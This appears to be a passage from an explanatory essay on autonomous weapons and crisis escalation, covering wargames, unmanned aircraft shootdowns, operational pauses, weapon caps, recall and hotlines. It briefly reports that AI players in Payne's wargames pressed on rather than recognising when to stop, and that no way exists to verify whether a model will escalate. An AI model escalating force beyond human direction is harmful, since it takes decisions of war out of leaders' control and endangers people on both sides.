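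The experiment can't support CSIS's broad conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own". With about 15 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a huge difference, such as 30 per cent of one group choosing a military response and 80 per cent of the other. The players also had time to talk, and no machine could fire without them. The result suggests that not knowing how good a rival's AI is doesn't by itself make experienced people reckless.

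RAND, an American research organisation, included fast-acting machines in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, and their speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is the most direct evidence for the flash war argument, but an exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible without showing how likely it is.

The players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Payne cites survey experiments in which nuclear threats seemed more credible when they were backed by an automated system, because people had less power to back down. A government might therefore give up control on purpose to frighten its opponent. If the opponent does the same, neither can easily stop a mistake.

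### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Unmanned aircraft may also make escalation less likely, because no crew dies when one is lost. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian unmanned aircraft, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the crew explained the difference. He presented American national security professionals with a crisis in which an enemy shot down a US aircraft, and varied only whether anyone was aboard.

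Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports that every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, while none of the teams that lost an unmanned one proposed retaliatory strikes. This suggests that the crew mattered a great deal to these players. Military Times (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond in the same way.

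The effect on the whole crisis is less clear, because leaders also take more risks with unmanned aircraft. CNAS asked experts and members of the public about this in a 2016 survey experiment. The AFCEA summary gives these figures:

| Willing to | Unmanned aircraft | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send it into contested territory | Almost 70% | 38% |
| Shoot down the enemy's | 71% | 58% |
| Retaliate with force for losing one | 23% | 67% |

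Multiplying the three figures puts the chance that a crisis goes from a patrol to retaliation at about 11 per cent for unmanned aircraft and 15 per cent for crewed ones. The calculation is crude because it treats the answers as independent, but it suggests that the extra risks cancel most of the benefit.

A confrontation does not always end with the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In 2018, Israel escalated after shooting down an Iranian one in Israeli airspace. It attacked 12 related targets in Syria, according to CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from 2023, uses game theory to argue that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success and lowering its cost. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people will probably still have to suffer and die for wars to end.

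Lin-Greenberg's players could hold back because the decision to retaliate was theirs. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a US Navy unmanned aircraft worth $130 million, President Trump said it "would have made a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. Software that fired back within seconds would have left no time to consider that no one was. The calming effect of unmanned aircraft therefore depends on people deciding whether to retaliate.

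Better information might also calm a crisis. CSIS argues that states often fight because they misjudge each other, and that software that reduces this uncertainty should help deterrence. It adds that a warning system trained on past data would rate war as unlikely, because wars are rare. This may hold for software that analyses troop movements over several days, but designers of air defence software may prefer false alarms to missed missiles. The Patriot's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile contributed to the deaths of two RAF airmen.

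A slow response can also cause escalation. Suppose missiles could destroy an air force's jets on the ground in 12 minutes, but its commander needs 30 minutes to get permission to use the jets. The commander then has a reason to ask for permission before any attack has begun. A fast defence that reliably protects the base reduces the pressure to ask early.

### Slowing down on purpose

Commanders have often chosen to go slower. Boyd and Teakle both allowed for this, Boyd to keep the enemy guessing and Teakle to let a commander understand the problem first. A pause is usually worthwhile if it is likely to bring information that would change the decision and the enemy can't do much with the extra time.

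An operational pause is a planned halt in a campaign, usually to rest and resupply. In late March 2003 American ground forces stopped for several days south of Baghdad to bring up supplies and secure the roads behind them. Aircraft kept attacking the Iraqi divisions ahead, so the Iraqis gained little from the halt. An air force can similarly slow one part of a campaign without stopping the rest.

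Without pauses, a force can outrun its supplies. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term "culminating point" for the moment when an attacker begins to lose its advantage. Payne found that his AI players pressed on more often than they recognised when to stop, which is a reason not to let similar software judge when to stop.

A force can also attack faster than it can learn the results. Suppose pictures of the damage take 24 hours to arrive, but software orders another attack every six hours until it has proof of success. The software may order three more attacks on a building that the first one destroyed.

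Attacking faster than political leaders can give direction can do more harm. In December 1966 American aircraft bombed targets around Hanoi while Polish diplomats were trying to arrange secret talks between the United States and North Vietnam. President Johnson's government had approved the targets weeks earlier, but bad weather had delayed the raids. The talks never took place. Historians disagree about whether they would have achieved anything, but the raids didn't help. An autonomous aircraft with standing permission to attack could cause the same problem within hours.

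The most practical compromise is to automate defence and slow down attack. Software could shoot down missiles heading for a base or a ship, while a person decides whether to strike the launcher. In the example over the strait, the first side would shoot only at the four missiles, and the exchange would stop there unless someone chose to continue it. If the launcher needs half an hour to reload, the commander can spend most of that time finding out what happened, but waiting is riskier if it has more missiles ready.

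The line between defence and attack isn't always clear. One side may see shooting down a crewed aircraft just outside a country's border as defence, while the other may see it as an attack. Automatic defences also make mistakes, as the Patriot did. The compromise works best against missiles and unmanned aircraft far from civilian air routes, where a mistaken shot is least likely to kill anyone.

### Limits, recall and hotlines

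Petraeus and Flanagan want commanders to set limits on area, time and targets in advance, along with conditions for abandoning the mission. They suggest, for example, requiring human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. An air force can adopt such limits without a treaty. The limits would help keep a mistake local, but a two-hour time limit would not stop an exchange that is over in ten minutes.

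A cap on the number of weapons would be more useful for that. Suppose each side in the strait may fire only eight before a commander has to approve more, and each reply is meant to be twice the last attack. The first side fires four, the second fires eight and the first fires its remaining four. The exchange then stops at 16 weapons instead of 252, unless a commander approves more. An enemy who learned the number could use decoys to exhaust it, so the cap should apply to attacks and not to defence against incoming missiles.

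Petraeus and Flanagan also want humans to decide when to escalate. That is sensible, but ordering it isn't enough, because software may fire a shot that its owner considers routine but the enemy sees as the start of a war. Commanders would have to work out beforehand which targets an enemy would see that way, such as early-warning radars or headquarters that control nuclear weapons, and bar the software from attacking them.

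Recalling the aircraft is a remedy only if the link works, and both sides are likely to be jamming in a crisis. The US Air Force's CCA fly home by default when they lose contact. That default makes sense in a crisis, when an abandoned attack usually does less harm than an unwanted one.

A hotline is too slow to interrupt the first few minutes of escalation, though it might prevent the next round. In Payne's games, players couldn't tell an opponent's accident from a deliberate attack. A leader could call to explain an accident, and grounding the type of aircraft involved would make the explanation more believable. But the other side has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in 2026, but it will be of little use if calls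 go unanswered again.

Rules for encounters between aircraft could prevent some incidents. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American unmanned aircraft over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and hit it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) points out that these actions would have violated the US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had had a crew. Extending such agreements to unmanned aircraft looks easier than limiting their software. Each side can see how close the other's aircraft come, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that nobody yet has a way to verify whether an advanced model will escalate.
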